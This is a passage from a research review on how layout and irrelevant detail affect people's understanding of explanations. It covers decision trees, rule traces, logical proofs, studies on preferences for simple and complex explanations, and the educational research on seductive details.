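Experience mattered more on some tasks than on others. People with doctorates in data mining classified animals about two seconds faster than students, and both groups made few mistakes. When the task was to find an unusual property of a group, such as being a bird that can't fly, the experts got 89 percent right and the students 64 percent. Testing only students can therefore make a tree seem harder than it is for specialists.

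### The same content in a different layout

Some layouts make it easier to find the relevant part. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. With such a table, readers don't have to decide which of several rules applies.

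In a more recent experiment, the best explanation format depended on what was measured. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 22 clinicians each diagnose 40 simulated lung cases with help from a conversational AI system. The system explained its suggestions in one of four formats, which presented the evidence differently without adding to it. After every five cases, the clinicians rated their mental workload and their trust in the system.

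| Format | Accuracy | Time per case | Workload | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 s | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 s | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 s | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 s | 8.4 | 3.5 |

The format significantly affected every measure except accuracy. Flowcharts were slowest, perhaps because they had more boxes and paths to follow. Highlighted text was the most popular, though clinicians rated it as more work than a decision tree.

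The fastest format also changed with the quality of the AI's advice. When the AI was usually right, clinicians took 79 seconds with a decision tree and 85 with a table. When it made more mistakes, they took 107 seconds with a tree and 91 with a table. The researchers think clinicians spent the extra time checking the advice. If so, a decision tree lets clinicians accept advice quickly but makes it slower to check, which would not show up in an experiment with a flawless system.

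### When difficulty causes delay and when it causes errors

Chu and colleagues found differences in time but not in accuracy, as did Lage and colleagues. One reason is that people can often stay accurate by slowing down. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes how this speed-accuracy trade-off complicates the interpretation of answer times. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they kept only people who had already shown that they could do the task. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when they asked for quick answers or set a time limit.

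Easy tasks have a similar effect. Chu's clinicians chose among three diagnoses and were right at least 95 percent of the time in every format, which left little room for improvement. In the experiment by Piltaver and colleagues, accuracy stayed steady on questions that took less than about ten seconds and began to fall on slower ones. On the quicker questions, people seem to have made up for extra difficulty by taking longer.

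An unchanged error rate therefore doesn't show that a feature is harmless. In an emergency, readers may not have the extra seconds, and the feature could then cause mistakes. In the 2026 ASP experiment, errors were common enough to reveal a difference in accuracy as well as in time.

### Soundness and completeness

The effect of shortening an explanation also depends on whether it becomes less sound or less complete. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. A trace that gives "lives in water" as a reason why a flower needs water is sound but incomplete, because a flower that lives in mud would also need water. Clustering the two reasons as "water or mud" makes the trace more complete. Dropping the condition about spiky leaves from the scent rule makes the rule unsound for flowers in general.

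Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations in a 2013 qualitative study of a recommendation system. As Lage and colleagues describe the study, completeness was important for giving people an accurate picture of how the system worked. This fits the suspicion that clustered explanations helped in the 2026 ASP experiment because they mentioned habitats that the default left out.

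Sometimes a designer has to give up completeness anyway. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues look for the best subset of a decision tree's rules to teach people who will then classify cases themselves. Each additional rule covers more cases but gives people more to learn. If people did better with a smaller subset, that would show that even relevant rules can take more effort to learn than their added coverage justifies.

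To isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, an experiment has to compare explanations that lead to the same answers.

### Leaving out questions that cannot change the answer

A 2026 experiment on military checkpoints meets this condition. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught 186 people to tell suicide attackers from civilians in videos of approaching vehicles. One group learned a short decision tree:

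```
passengers in the vehicle                     → civilian
driver alone, not slowing down                → hostile
driver alone, slowing down, other warnings    → hostile
driver alone, slowing down, no other warnings → civilian
```

A second group learned a complete tree, which always uses all three questions and so has eight endpoints. A third group learned a table that gave a risk for each of the eight combinations, and a rule to shoot if the risk was above 50 percent. For each vehicle, all three led to the same decision.

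None of the three questions is irrelevant under the definitions from answer set programming. Without the question about speed, for example, a lone driver who slows down and one who doesn't would look the same, although one may be a civilian and the other is hostile. But if there is a passenger, speed doesn't matter. The short tree therefore removes a question only from the cases where it can't affect the answer, which is more selective than deleting it from the whole program.

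Participants studied their tree or table for three minutes and then classified vehicles from memory, with feedback after each one. They continued until they had classified all eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 15 minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce what they had learned.

| | Short tree | Complete tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
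| Median number of trials needed | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time spent on feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average recall score | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| People with perfect recall | 94% | 79% | 48% |

The short tree did better on every measure, including time and accuracy. A vehicle reached the checkpoint in 17 to 28 seconds, which limited how much people could slow down to avoid errors. People made these errors during training, so the errors partly reflect how fast people learned rather than how well they would do afterwards.

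The comparison with the complete tree is the cleanest, because the table also differs in format and contains percentages. The abstract calls all the effects large, but the differences between the two trees are rated small to medium in the detailed results. The differences in learning are well supported (p = 0.005 for trials and 0.0007 for feedback time), but those in errors (p = 0.035) and recall (p = 0.020) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for these four comparisons.

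Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table, the longer versions, reported simplifying what they learned into one rule, which was to shoot if the driver is alone and there is at least one other sign of danger. Only one user of the short tree did so. Irrelevant detail may therefore slow readers down partly because they have to work out that it is irrelevant, which users of the short tree don't have to do.

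The benefit for memory varied with numeracy. People who scored low on a numeracy test remembered the complete tree and the table less well than people who scored high, but numeracy made no visible difference to recall of the short tree (p = 0.045 for the interaction). Almost none of the participants had military experience, so it is unclear whether trained soldiers would benefit as much.

### Two factors or eight

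The same test is possible for models that use numbers instead of rules. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two factors, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's formula, with terms such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predicted price.

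For the typical apartments in the test, the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so the six additional factors were irrelevant in these cases, much as spiky leaves are irrelevant on a list of spiky flowers. All participants could see all eight facts about each apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). Those who saw the eight-factor formula did worse than the other three groups that used a model, two of which saw no formula. Their own price estimates were also less accurate (p = 0.007). Both results recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. The comparisons that single out the eight-factor formula were unplanned, but chance is unlikely to explain results that appeared in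 both experiments.

Showing participants only two factors and a formula did not help them use the model better. They departed from its predictions as much as participants who saw eight factors and no formula, even though copying the predictions would have made participants more accurate. Being able to predict a model's output and knowing when to rely on it appear to be separate skills.

The experimenters also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The number of factors in the formula made little difference to this result.

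This was probably because the numbers drew attention away from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, which no longer differed significantly between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

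The formula is still relevant, however, because the price per bathroom reveals the flaw, and the researchers used it to design apartments that would fool the model. The formula helped people who were looking for weaknesses but hindered people who were pricing one apartment. An extra sentence about the apartment they were pricing, rather than a shorter explanation, helped the second group.

### Are shorter proofs easier to follow?

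Logical proofs are closer to the explanations in the ASP experiments, because each line follows from earlier ones. Much of the research concerns description logics, the formal languages used to write ontologies. An ontology is a collection of definitions that a computer can reason with. For example, an ontology of anatomy might state that a bursa is an internal structure and that an internal structure is a body structure.

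One way to shorten such a proof is to merge a chain of steps into one sentence. In *Applying a Model of Text Comprehension to Automated Verbalizations of EL Derivations*, Perleth, Schiller and Glimm describe a program that does this, producing sentences of the form "since a bursa is an A, which is a B, which is a C, a bursa is a C". This drops the intermediate conclusions but keeps every fact that the proof depends on. Their earlier work also considered leaving out steps that seemed trivial, which is safe only if readers know enough to fill the gap.

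*In the Heart of the Beholder*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, summarises four of their earlier studies, in which participants clearly preferred shorter proofs to longer ones and tree diagrams to text. The preference was stronger among people who were better at logical reasoning. But the team had trouble drawing firm conclusions from participants' measured performance, whether they were logicians or internet users, so the preference doesn't establish that shorter proofs are better understood.

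In a new experiment, the researchers tested whether readers need less of a proof when they already know part of it. They analysed data from 95 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom studied two proofs, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of the proofs, participants watched a video that explained the background to about half of its steps. Both proofs started collapsed, and participants clicked to open as many steps as they needed.

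| Measure | Effect of watching the video |
|---|---|
| Steps opened | p = 0.80 |
| Time | p = 0.60 |
| Rated difficulty | p = 0.22 |

Background knowledge made no significant difference to any of these measures or to comprehension. Practice seems to have mattered more. Of 102 people, including seven logicians who took the same test later, 77 were faster on their second proof than on their first, but only 46 were faster on the proof for which they had seen the video.

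This is weak evidence against shorter proofs, because everyone had access to the same full proof and the experiment measured only how much of it they chose to open. Interviews with the logicians revealed further problems. Some opened every step because they didn't trust their memory of the video. Others found that they could fill in the comprehension test from its wording without looking at the proof. The instructions were to open steps only when necessary but also to answer questions about the whole proof, and participants resolved this conflict differently. The logicians tended to rate the proof as slightly easy after the video and slightly difficult without it, but seven people are too few to establish a difference.

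A better test would give some readers the full proof and others a version without the steps they have just learned, then ask both groups to find an error in their version. The questions would also have to be hard enough for an explanation to help. In another of the team's studies, 63 computer science students judged whether statements followed from a small ontology. Neither of the two kinds of explanation tested improved scores, but students who received no explanation already averaged 21.2 out of 24, which left almost no room for improvement.

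Perleth and colleagues used error detection to study how proofs connect their sentences, rather than how long proofs are. According to the theory of reading they drew on, a sentence is harder to understand if it shares no concept with the text before it, because the reader has to search for the connection. Their program sometimes interrupted a proof to establish a fact about two new concepts and only later explained why the fact mattered. One remedy was to mention one of these concepts beforehand in an added intermediate conclusion, which made the proof longer.

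Seventeen people judged whether such proofs contained a mistake. They were right in 16 of 23 judgments about the connected versions and 15 of 24 about the disconnected ones, but the study was far too small to show whether the links helped. It does identify a risk that condensing proofs automatically may remove a step that is logically unnecessary but connects two parts of the argument for the reader.

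## Why do people often like explanations with unnecessary detail?

People who studied logical proofs preferred short ones, but people judging other kinds of explanation often rate a more detailed version as highly or higher. Researchers rely on such ratings because they are easy to collect. But most experiments on what people like asked only how satisfying, plausible or probable an explanation seemed. Participants never had to use the explanation, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would have helped them.

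### The case for simplicity

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. Grice was less sure of the second requirement, since extra information might only waste time. But he also saw that listeners may look for a point in the extra information and be misled. For example, a reader might wrongly conclude from unnecessary detail in a rule trace that slow-growing cacti must have few spines.

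Grice's maxim is about what speakers should do, but people might still enjoy hearing more than they need. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether people prefer simpler explanations by asking students to act as doctors on an alien planet. A patient's two symptoms could be explained by one disease that always causes both, or by two other diseases that cause one symptom each. When students chose the most satisfying explanation, 96 percent picked the single disease.

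That may only reflect probability, because having one disease is usually more likely than having two. In a second experiment, 144 students therefore also learned how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 250 and 220 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the number of aliens with both of the common ones is about

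750 × (250/750) × (220/750) ≈ 73

The pair is therefore about 1.5 times as likely as the single disease, but 61 percent of students still chose the single disease. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, 39 percent did. Lombrozo estimated that the students as a group began by treating the single disease as about four times as likely as the pair, then adjusted for the numbers. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since most students could solve a similar multiplication problem, and those who did were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

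The preference largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. Only 17 percent of those who read that about 73 aliens had both diseases chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity when they haven't worked out the probabilities. This reliance can also distort their memory. In another experiment, 108 participants saw test results for individual aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely, participants who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 percent, and those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8 percent. The true figure was about 7 percent. Neuroscience News summarises findings on the same bias by the psychologist Vrantsidis, who recommends asking explicitly whether there might be several causes, including ones nobody has mentioned.

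Students could also choose the disease that explains everything plus a second one that isn't needed, but nobody who did so gave reasons suggesting that they meant to. Lombrozo's results don't imply that people will object to unnecessary details in a rule trace. An extra disease is a new claim that may be false, whereas the details in a trace are usually facts that the reader already accepts, such as the number of spines on a cactus. Repeating them doesn't make the explanation any less likely to be true.

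### When several causes seem better than one

An explanation can also be too simple for the evidence. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, separate an explanation's prior probability, which is how likely its causes were before anyone saw the evidence, from its fit, which is how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

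odds of A over B = (prior of A ÷ prior of B) × (fit of A ÷ fit of B)

Suppose a plane crashes, and landing systems, wings and engines each fail independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A failed landing system is 1,000 times as likely in advance as a joint failure of the wings and engine. If either would certainly cause a crash, the simpler explanation remains 1,000 times as likely after the crash. Now suppose black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If a failed landing system would produce both the smoke and the crash only once in 10,000 cases, while the joint failure would always produce both, the odds of the simpler explanation against the more complex one are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the more complex explanation is now 10 times as likely.

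Johnson and colleagues propose that people estimate both quantities from the number of causes, taking fewer causes as a sign of a higher prior and more causes as a sign of a better fit. They tested this on 71 people with made-up diseases of elves and similar creatures, using a scale from −5 (strongly favouring one disease) to 5 (strongly favouring two). Some participants judged whether they were more likely to meet an elf with one disease or an elf with two at random, and they favoured one disease (−2.19). Others judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms and favoured the one with two diseases (1.41), although they had no information about how often any disease caused its symptoms. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) regard this as direct support for the link between simplicity and prior probability, which could only be inferred from people's choices in the earlier experiments.

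The balance varies with the subject. For physical events, such as disturbances in ultraviolet waves, people thought a single cause was more likely in advance and did not clearly think two causes fit better. For social events, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team, they thought two causes fit better but did not think a single cause was more likely in advance. When another 390 people judged which explanation was most likely overall, they still favoured one cause in both domains, but less strongly for social events.

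Participants also favoured one cause less strongly when the causes were unreliable. This result is harder to interpret, because they then saw "80%" next to the single cause and "90%" next to each of the two others. Multiplying the two 90% figures gives 81%, about the same as 80%, but someone who didn't multiply might have favoured the larger number. Johnson and colleagues argue that, in that case, preferences would have kept shifting as the gap between the numbers widened. In an earlier experiment, preferences shifted at first, then stopped.

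*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simplicity also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. It was strongest when one or two causes explained two separate effects, as in the alien task. It was modest when they explained a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

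People seem to like explanations with several causes even more outside such puzzles. In one experiment, 235 people rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users ask for explanations of things like laws and historical events. Answers that gave more independent causes got higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.64), as did longer answers (0.60). The researchers then wrote two explanations for each of six questions and joined them to make a third. For example, one explanation for why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy was that rural families and ethnic minorities were exempt, and the other was that people were living longer and rich couples could pay the fines. Ninety new participants rated the joined version higher than the average of its parts on all six questions, and significantly higher than the better part on three.

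A second cause isn't unnecessary if it contributed to the outcome, but participants don't seem to have checked whether the causes were real. One explanation credited a falling death rate, although China's death rate had risen slightly. The results may differ from Lombrozo's because her students had to work out which causes were present, while readers of the forum answers could take the causes as given and judge how fully they explained the outcome.

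### Irrelevant facts and exact values

Another set of experiments more closely resembles removal and clustering. Sixty-one people read a newspaper-style report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it. The abstract explanation gave general causes, such as a steep slope and sparse vegetation. The concrete one gave exact values, such as a slope of 37 degrees. The longest repeated the exact values and added three irrelevant facts, including the colour of the soil and whether the plants were edible. The abstract explanation got the lowest ratings, and adding the irrelevant facts made no significant difference. The ratings followed the same pattern when another 61 people read a report about a poor strawberry harvest.

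Leaving out the edible plants is an example of removal. Replacing "37 degrees" with "steep" resembles clustering, because "steep" covers many slopes. The researchers then tested each change separately by asking people to rate short explanations of everyday events on a slider from poor to excellent.

| Change | Participants | Average rating with less detail | Average rating with more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
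| Adding an irrelevant fact | 61 | **76.2** | 69.7 |
| Adding an irrelevant fact, different events | 44 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Giving an exact value instead of a general one | 60 | 67.3 | **77.1** |
| Giving an obscure exact term instead of a general one | 36 | **82.5** | 68.2 |

Bold marks the significantly higher rating in each row. In the third row, a driver crashed after drinking either an excessive amount of alcohol or eight vodkas and three gin and tonics. In the fourth, a warehouse caught fire because it contained either a highly flammable material or ethyl chloride, a name from which most readers can't tell why the warehouse burned.

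These participants penalised irrelevant facts in one experiment and were indifferent to them in the others. They liked precision about relevant facts, provided they could see why the facts mattered. Removing irrelevant detail should therefore not lower an explanation's ratings, though clustering may.

In the 2026 experiment on answer set programs, by contrast, participants who read clustered explanations were more accurate. The experiments are only loosely comparable, because "water or mud" still names the habitat, while "steep" leaves out the number. The tasks also differed. The raters were thinking about one event, for which exact values are informative, while the other participants had to judge new cases, for which a general condition is more useful. The researchers who ran the landslide experiments similarly say that an insurance agent wants the details of one car accident, while a policymaker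 wants to know what would prevent others.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known evidence that people like irrelevant detail comes from a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. A bad one just restates the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The researchers included in some explanations the statement that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

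*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the 48 experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. In their own online experiment, 430 people rated up to four explanations each. The irrelevant sentence raised ratings among people with little scientific training, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased (p < 0.001). The paper's estimates imply that the benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in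 natural science and a PhD in neuroscience.

Their classroom experiment had a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the finding about shared knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 to 0.07). The choice of topic may be part of the reason, since ratings in the online experiment varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations.

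Väth and colleagues cite several studies that found length alone doesn't explain the effect. Pictures of the brain don't seem to influence people the way text does. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to confirm an early report of such an influence. Comparing explanations side by side helps only partly. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes experiments by Weisberg's team in which people usually picked the good explanation over the bad one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

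### Longer rules

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) uses the material closest to symbolic explanations. It distinguishes a model's comprehensibility, again measured by accuracy on new cases, from its plausibility, or how likely people are to accept it. The experiments measured only plausibility. In five of them, 390 online workers made about 3,000 judgments on pairs of computer-learned rules about traffic accidents, cities, films and mushrooms. Most pairs contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Participants did not generally find the shorter rule more plausible, and in two of the four domains they weakly preferred the longer one.

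Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In a 1983 experiment that Lombrozo cites, people thought the United States more likely to break off relations with the Soviet Union after a Soviet invasion of Poland than to break them off at all. An extra condition in a rule works differently, however. Compare these two rules:

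```
white veil                 → poisonous
white veil and silky stalk → poisonous
```

If the first rule holds for every mushroom, so does the second, because it is the same claim about fewer mushrooms. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms is right to trust the second rule at least as much as the first. But the longer rule in each pair was not always the shorter one with a condition added, so this can't explain every judgment in the experiments. Many of the paired rules were about equally reliable, but participants in the first two experiments had no figures showing this.

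The same reasoning sometimes supports keeping a detail. A reader who finds the original rule about scented flowers more believable than the version without spiky leaves has good reason to, unless the reader is also told which flowers the shorter rule covers.

The content of the conditions also affects plausibility. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to a rule that a city has a high quality of living if many events take place there, and low ratings to a rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The second rule probably got low ratings mainly because people couldn't see what airlines have to do with quality of living, and less because it is longer.

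### Testing the proposed reasons

Detail might make an explanation more appealing by suggesting that its author is an expert. In the forum experiment, people gave higher ratings to answers they thought an expert had written, and they tended to think experts had written the complex ones. But perceived expertise did not significantly account for the link between complexity and quality (p = 0.088). Good writing may matter more, since how well an answer was written was one of the strongest predictors of its rating (0.79). Once the researchers controlled for this, length no longer predicted quality.

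The neuroscience results fit the expertise account somewhat better, since people who can judge the content for themselves have less need for signs of the writer's expertise. Researchers could test this account directly by telling every reader that a leading expert wrote the explanation. If detail works by signalling expertise, adding it should make little difference under those conditions.

The two rules of thumb in Johnson and colleagues' account apply to explanations that add causes. They explain less about how people treat irrelevant facts that everyone accepts, such as the edible plants on the hill, which neither lower the explanation's prior probability nor improve its fit. This could be why people often don't penalise such facts, but it doesn't explain why people would prefer an explanation that includes them.

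Grice's maxim suggests that readers assume whatever an explanation mentions must matter. They are more likely to do this when they can't judge relevance themselves, as with brain circuits or the attributes of an unfamiliar cactus. The landslide experiment is evidence against this explanation, at least for familiar subjects. Participants also rated how far each fact had caused the landslide and gave the irrelevant ones very low scores, so they recognised that these facts were irrelevant and didn't mind them.

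An experiment could distinguish between the two possibilities by marking the irrelevant lines as irrelevant. If ratings stayed the same but readers made fewer mistakes on new cases, the assumption would explain their mistakes but not why they like the unnecessary detail.

Irrelevant facts may also help people imagine what happened. Aronowitz and Lombrozo observe in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation* that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete detail, although most theories of explanation favour general relationships. In the landslide report, the hill was near a local festival, which doesn't explain the landslide but makes the scene easier to picture. The researchers suggest that this can make people feel they understand. They didn't measure how vividly people pictured the events, so this is untested.

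### Judging explanations by user ratings

A feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people's satisfaction with an explanation was often unrelated to its accuracy, and notes that even an empty label for a phenomenon can make an explanation more appealing. Among the preference experiments, the alien task came closest to having a right answer, and many people preferred the wrong one. In the version where the pair of diseases was more likely, changing the question from "most satisfying" to "most likely" did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the single disease (46 percent, compared with 61 percent originally).

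In experiments that measured both ratings and performance, the two did not always change together. In the 2026 experiment on answer set programs, the clustering group was more accurate but did not report significantly higher confidence or usefulness. Among the clinicians who diagnosed lung cases, trust varied with the format but accuracy hardly did. A designer who relied on ratings would have missed a possible improvement in the first case and might have expected a nonexistent one in the second.

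Ratings are still the right measure of whether people will accept an explanation, which matters because a correct explanation has no effect on someone who rejects it. But the result can depend on who does the rating, since laypeople may reward technical detail that the specialists an explanation is meant for would penalise. Testing one topic is not enough either, because ratings varied so much between the 18 psychological findings. Small samples are also risky, as a clear preference for the good explanation without neuroscience emerged in the classroom experiment only after about 400 students had taken part.

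To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test the same readers on new cases. They could also ask them which details could change without changing the conclusion. Someone who misread the cactus explanation might still rate it highly, but their answer to this question would reveal the mistake.

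## Does less detail help people learn a principle and apply it elsewhere?

Education researchers have studied for decades whether students learn more when a lesson leaves out irrelevant material. They usually test retention (how much of the lesson students remember) and transfer (how well students apply it to questions the lesson didn't answer). On average, irrelevant material lowers scores, but the effect is small and seems to depend on whether readers think they are supposed to learn the material.

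### Interesting but irrelevant material

A seductive detail is an interesting but irrelevant addition to a lesson, such as an anecdote about a swimmer in a thunderstorm in a text on how lightning forms. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) describes an early experiment in which 93 percent of people who read a plain passage reported all of its main ideas, compared with 43 percent when the passage included seductive details. However, the details made the passage nearly 40 percent longer, so the added length may have caused part of the difference.

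The table shows how far, in standard deviations, seductive details lowered scores in three meta-analyses. The figures for the first two come from Tislar and Steelman and from *Seductive details*, a guide for teachers from Australian Catholic University (ACU). The third is *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 conference paper.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Retention | Transfer | Overall |
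|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rey (2012) | 39 studies | 0.30 | 0.48 | – |
| Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) | 68 effects, 7,521 people | 0.37 | Not significant | 0.33 |
| *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026) | 177 effects, 50 studies | – | – | 0.16 |

If the newest estimate is right, an average student given the plain lesson would outscore about 56 percent of the students whose lesson included seductive details, compared with 50 percent if the details had no effect.

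The meta-analyses differ on whether details harm memory or transfer more. Rey found a larger effect on transfer, while the 2026 paper found the largest effect on comprehension, then recall, then transfer. In 2020, Sundararajan and Adesope found that details lowered scores by 0.41 in studies that measured both memory and transfer. They had only six results from studies that measured transfer alone, and these pointed towards a benefit.

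Sundararajan and Adesope also found that the harm was greater on paper than on screens, and when a detail stood next to an informative diagram or stayed in view throughout, according to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020). ACU adds that it was greater when students couldn't set their own pace. These are mostly comparisons between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Evidence on the position of a detail conflicts. ACU gives a large effect of 0.70 for details at the end of the material, but an experiment by Harp and Mayer found harm from details early in a lesson and not from late ones.

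### How a detail might interfere

Harp and Mayer proposed three mechanisms. *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a text on how coral reefs form.

The first mechanism is distraction, in which the detail takes attention away from the relevant material. The second is disruption, in which the detail breaks the connection between ideas. For example, a reader who has just learned the first step in reef formation might come to a paragraph about corals in medicine and then lose track of where the second step belongs. The third is diversion, in which the detail brings the wrong background knowledge to mind. The reader might take the text for a general description of corals and their uses, and so not look for a chain of causes.

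A six-line rule trace seems unlikely to cause disruption, because the reader can see all the conditions at once. But a single misleading line is enough to cause diversion. For example, someone who reads that a cactus grows slowly partly because it has few spines may start thinking about how spines relate to growth.

### The coral reef experiment

Wesenberg and colleagues tested 195 students in Germany, recruited online. All of them read the same 461-word text on reef formation. For three of the four groups, the researchers added five short paragraphs on the uses and benefits of corals. Other people had rated these paragraphs as interesting in a preliminary survey.

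One of these groups received no warning about the extra paragraphs. A second group saw them in grey boxes and was told beforehand that the boxes covered a separate topic. The last group saw the same boxes and was also told that their content was irrelevant to the learning goal and would not be on the test. Everyone then answered questions about what the text said, plus six transfer questions, such as why corals need to settle in places with light.

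| | No details | Unmarked details | Separate topic | Separate and irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention score | 15.0 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Transfer score (out of 6) | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Rated extraneous load (5 to 35) | 18.2 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.1 |
| Interest (8 to 56) | 37.9 | 42.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Time on the page | 160 s | 251 s | 235 s | 223 s |

Unmarked details lowered transfer by about three quarters of a standard deviation (p < 0.001). Retention was also 2.2 points lower, or about a third of a standard deviation. This difference was not significant, but it is close to the pooled estimates, and an experiment with only about 50 people per group could easily miss an effect of that size.

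Students with unmarked details spent 91 seconds longer on the page. At the reading speed of the group without details, that is enough time to read about 260 words, and the five paragraphs contained between 185 and 280. So the students probably didn't take much time away from the main text, which is evidence against the simplest form of distraction.

Ratings of extraneous load hardly differed either, although the 2026 meta-analysis identified extraneous load as the main way details do harm. Readers may not notice that a detail has misled them, and so have no reason to report extra effort.

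The details made the text more interesting, and students who were more interested scored higher. The researchers estimate that the added interest raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, far too little to offset the loss in transfer. Interest might matter more in a long course than in a six-line explanation, because a bored student can stop reading.

### Marking details instead of removing them

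Students who knew that the boxes covered a separate topic did as well on the transfer test as students who never saw the details. They reported reading 86 percent of the boxed text, so they hadn't just skipped it. Also telling students that the boxes were irrelevant didn't help further, and transfer scores were somewhat lower (p = 0.055).

An earlier experiment found almost the opposite. Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, gave 248 people six and a half minutes to study a page on how lightning forms. Some people's page included five photographs with captions about the consequences of lightning. People without the photographs recalled an average of 2.6 of the nine main ideas, and people who saw them with no warning recalled 1.8. Telling people that the photographs were irrelevant raised the average to 2.5. Telling them to treat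 the photographs as a separate topic raised it only to 2.1, not a significant improvement. Transfer scores did not differ significantly.

Kienitz and colleagues concluded that diversion causes the harm. People who received the irrelevance notice rated the photographs as less relevant and reported spending a smaller share of their time on them, which partly accounted for their better recall. If disruption were the cause, a separate-topic notice should have helped, since readers who see it know not to look for a connection. Wesenberg and colleagues suggest that readers can separate photographs from a text without a notice because photographs stand out, whereas an extra paragraph looks like all the others.

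In both experiments, unmarked details lowered average retention and transfer. Only the size of each drop differed, so the results on harm are closer than they appear from the significance tests. It is still unclear which notice works better. Wesenberg and colleagues say their result needs replication, and they changed the boxes and the instructions together, so either could have produced the benefit.

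An irrelevant condition in a rule trace has the same format as the relevant ones, as the number of spines did in the cactus explanation, so it is more like an unmarked paragraph than a photograph. A designer who wants to keep such conditions could list them separately, as facts about the cactus that don't affect its growth. No one has tested this with symbolic explanations.

### Irrelevant details that are dull

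Most irrelevant lines in a rule trace are not seductive. For example, few readers will find the number of spines on a cactus more interesting than the thickness of its stem. The trace may therefore lack the quality that makes irrelevant details harmful in a lesson.

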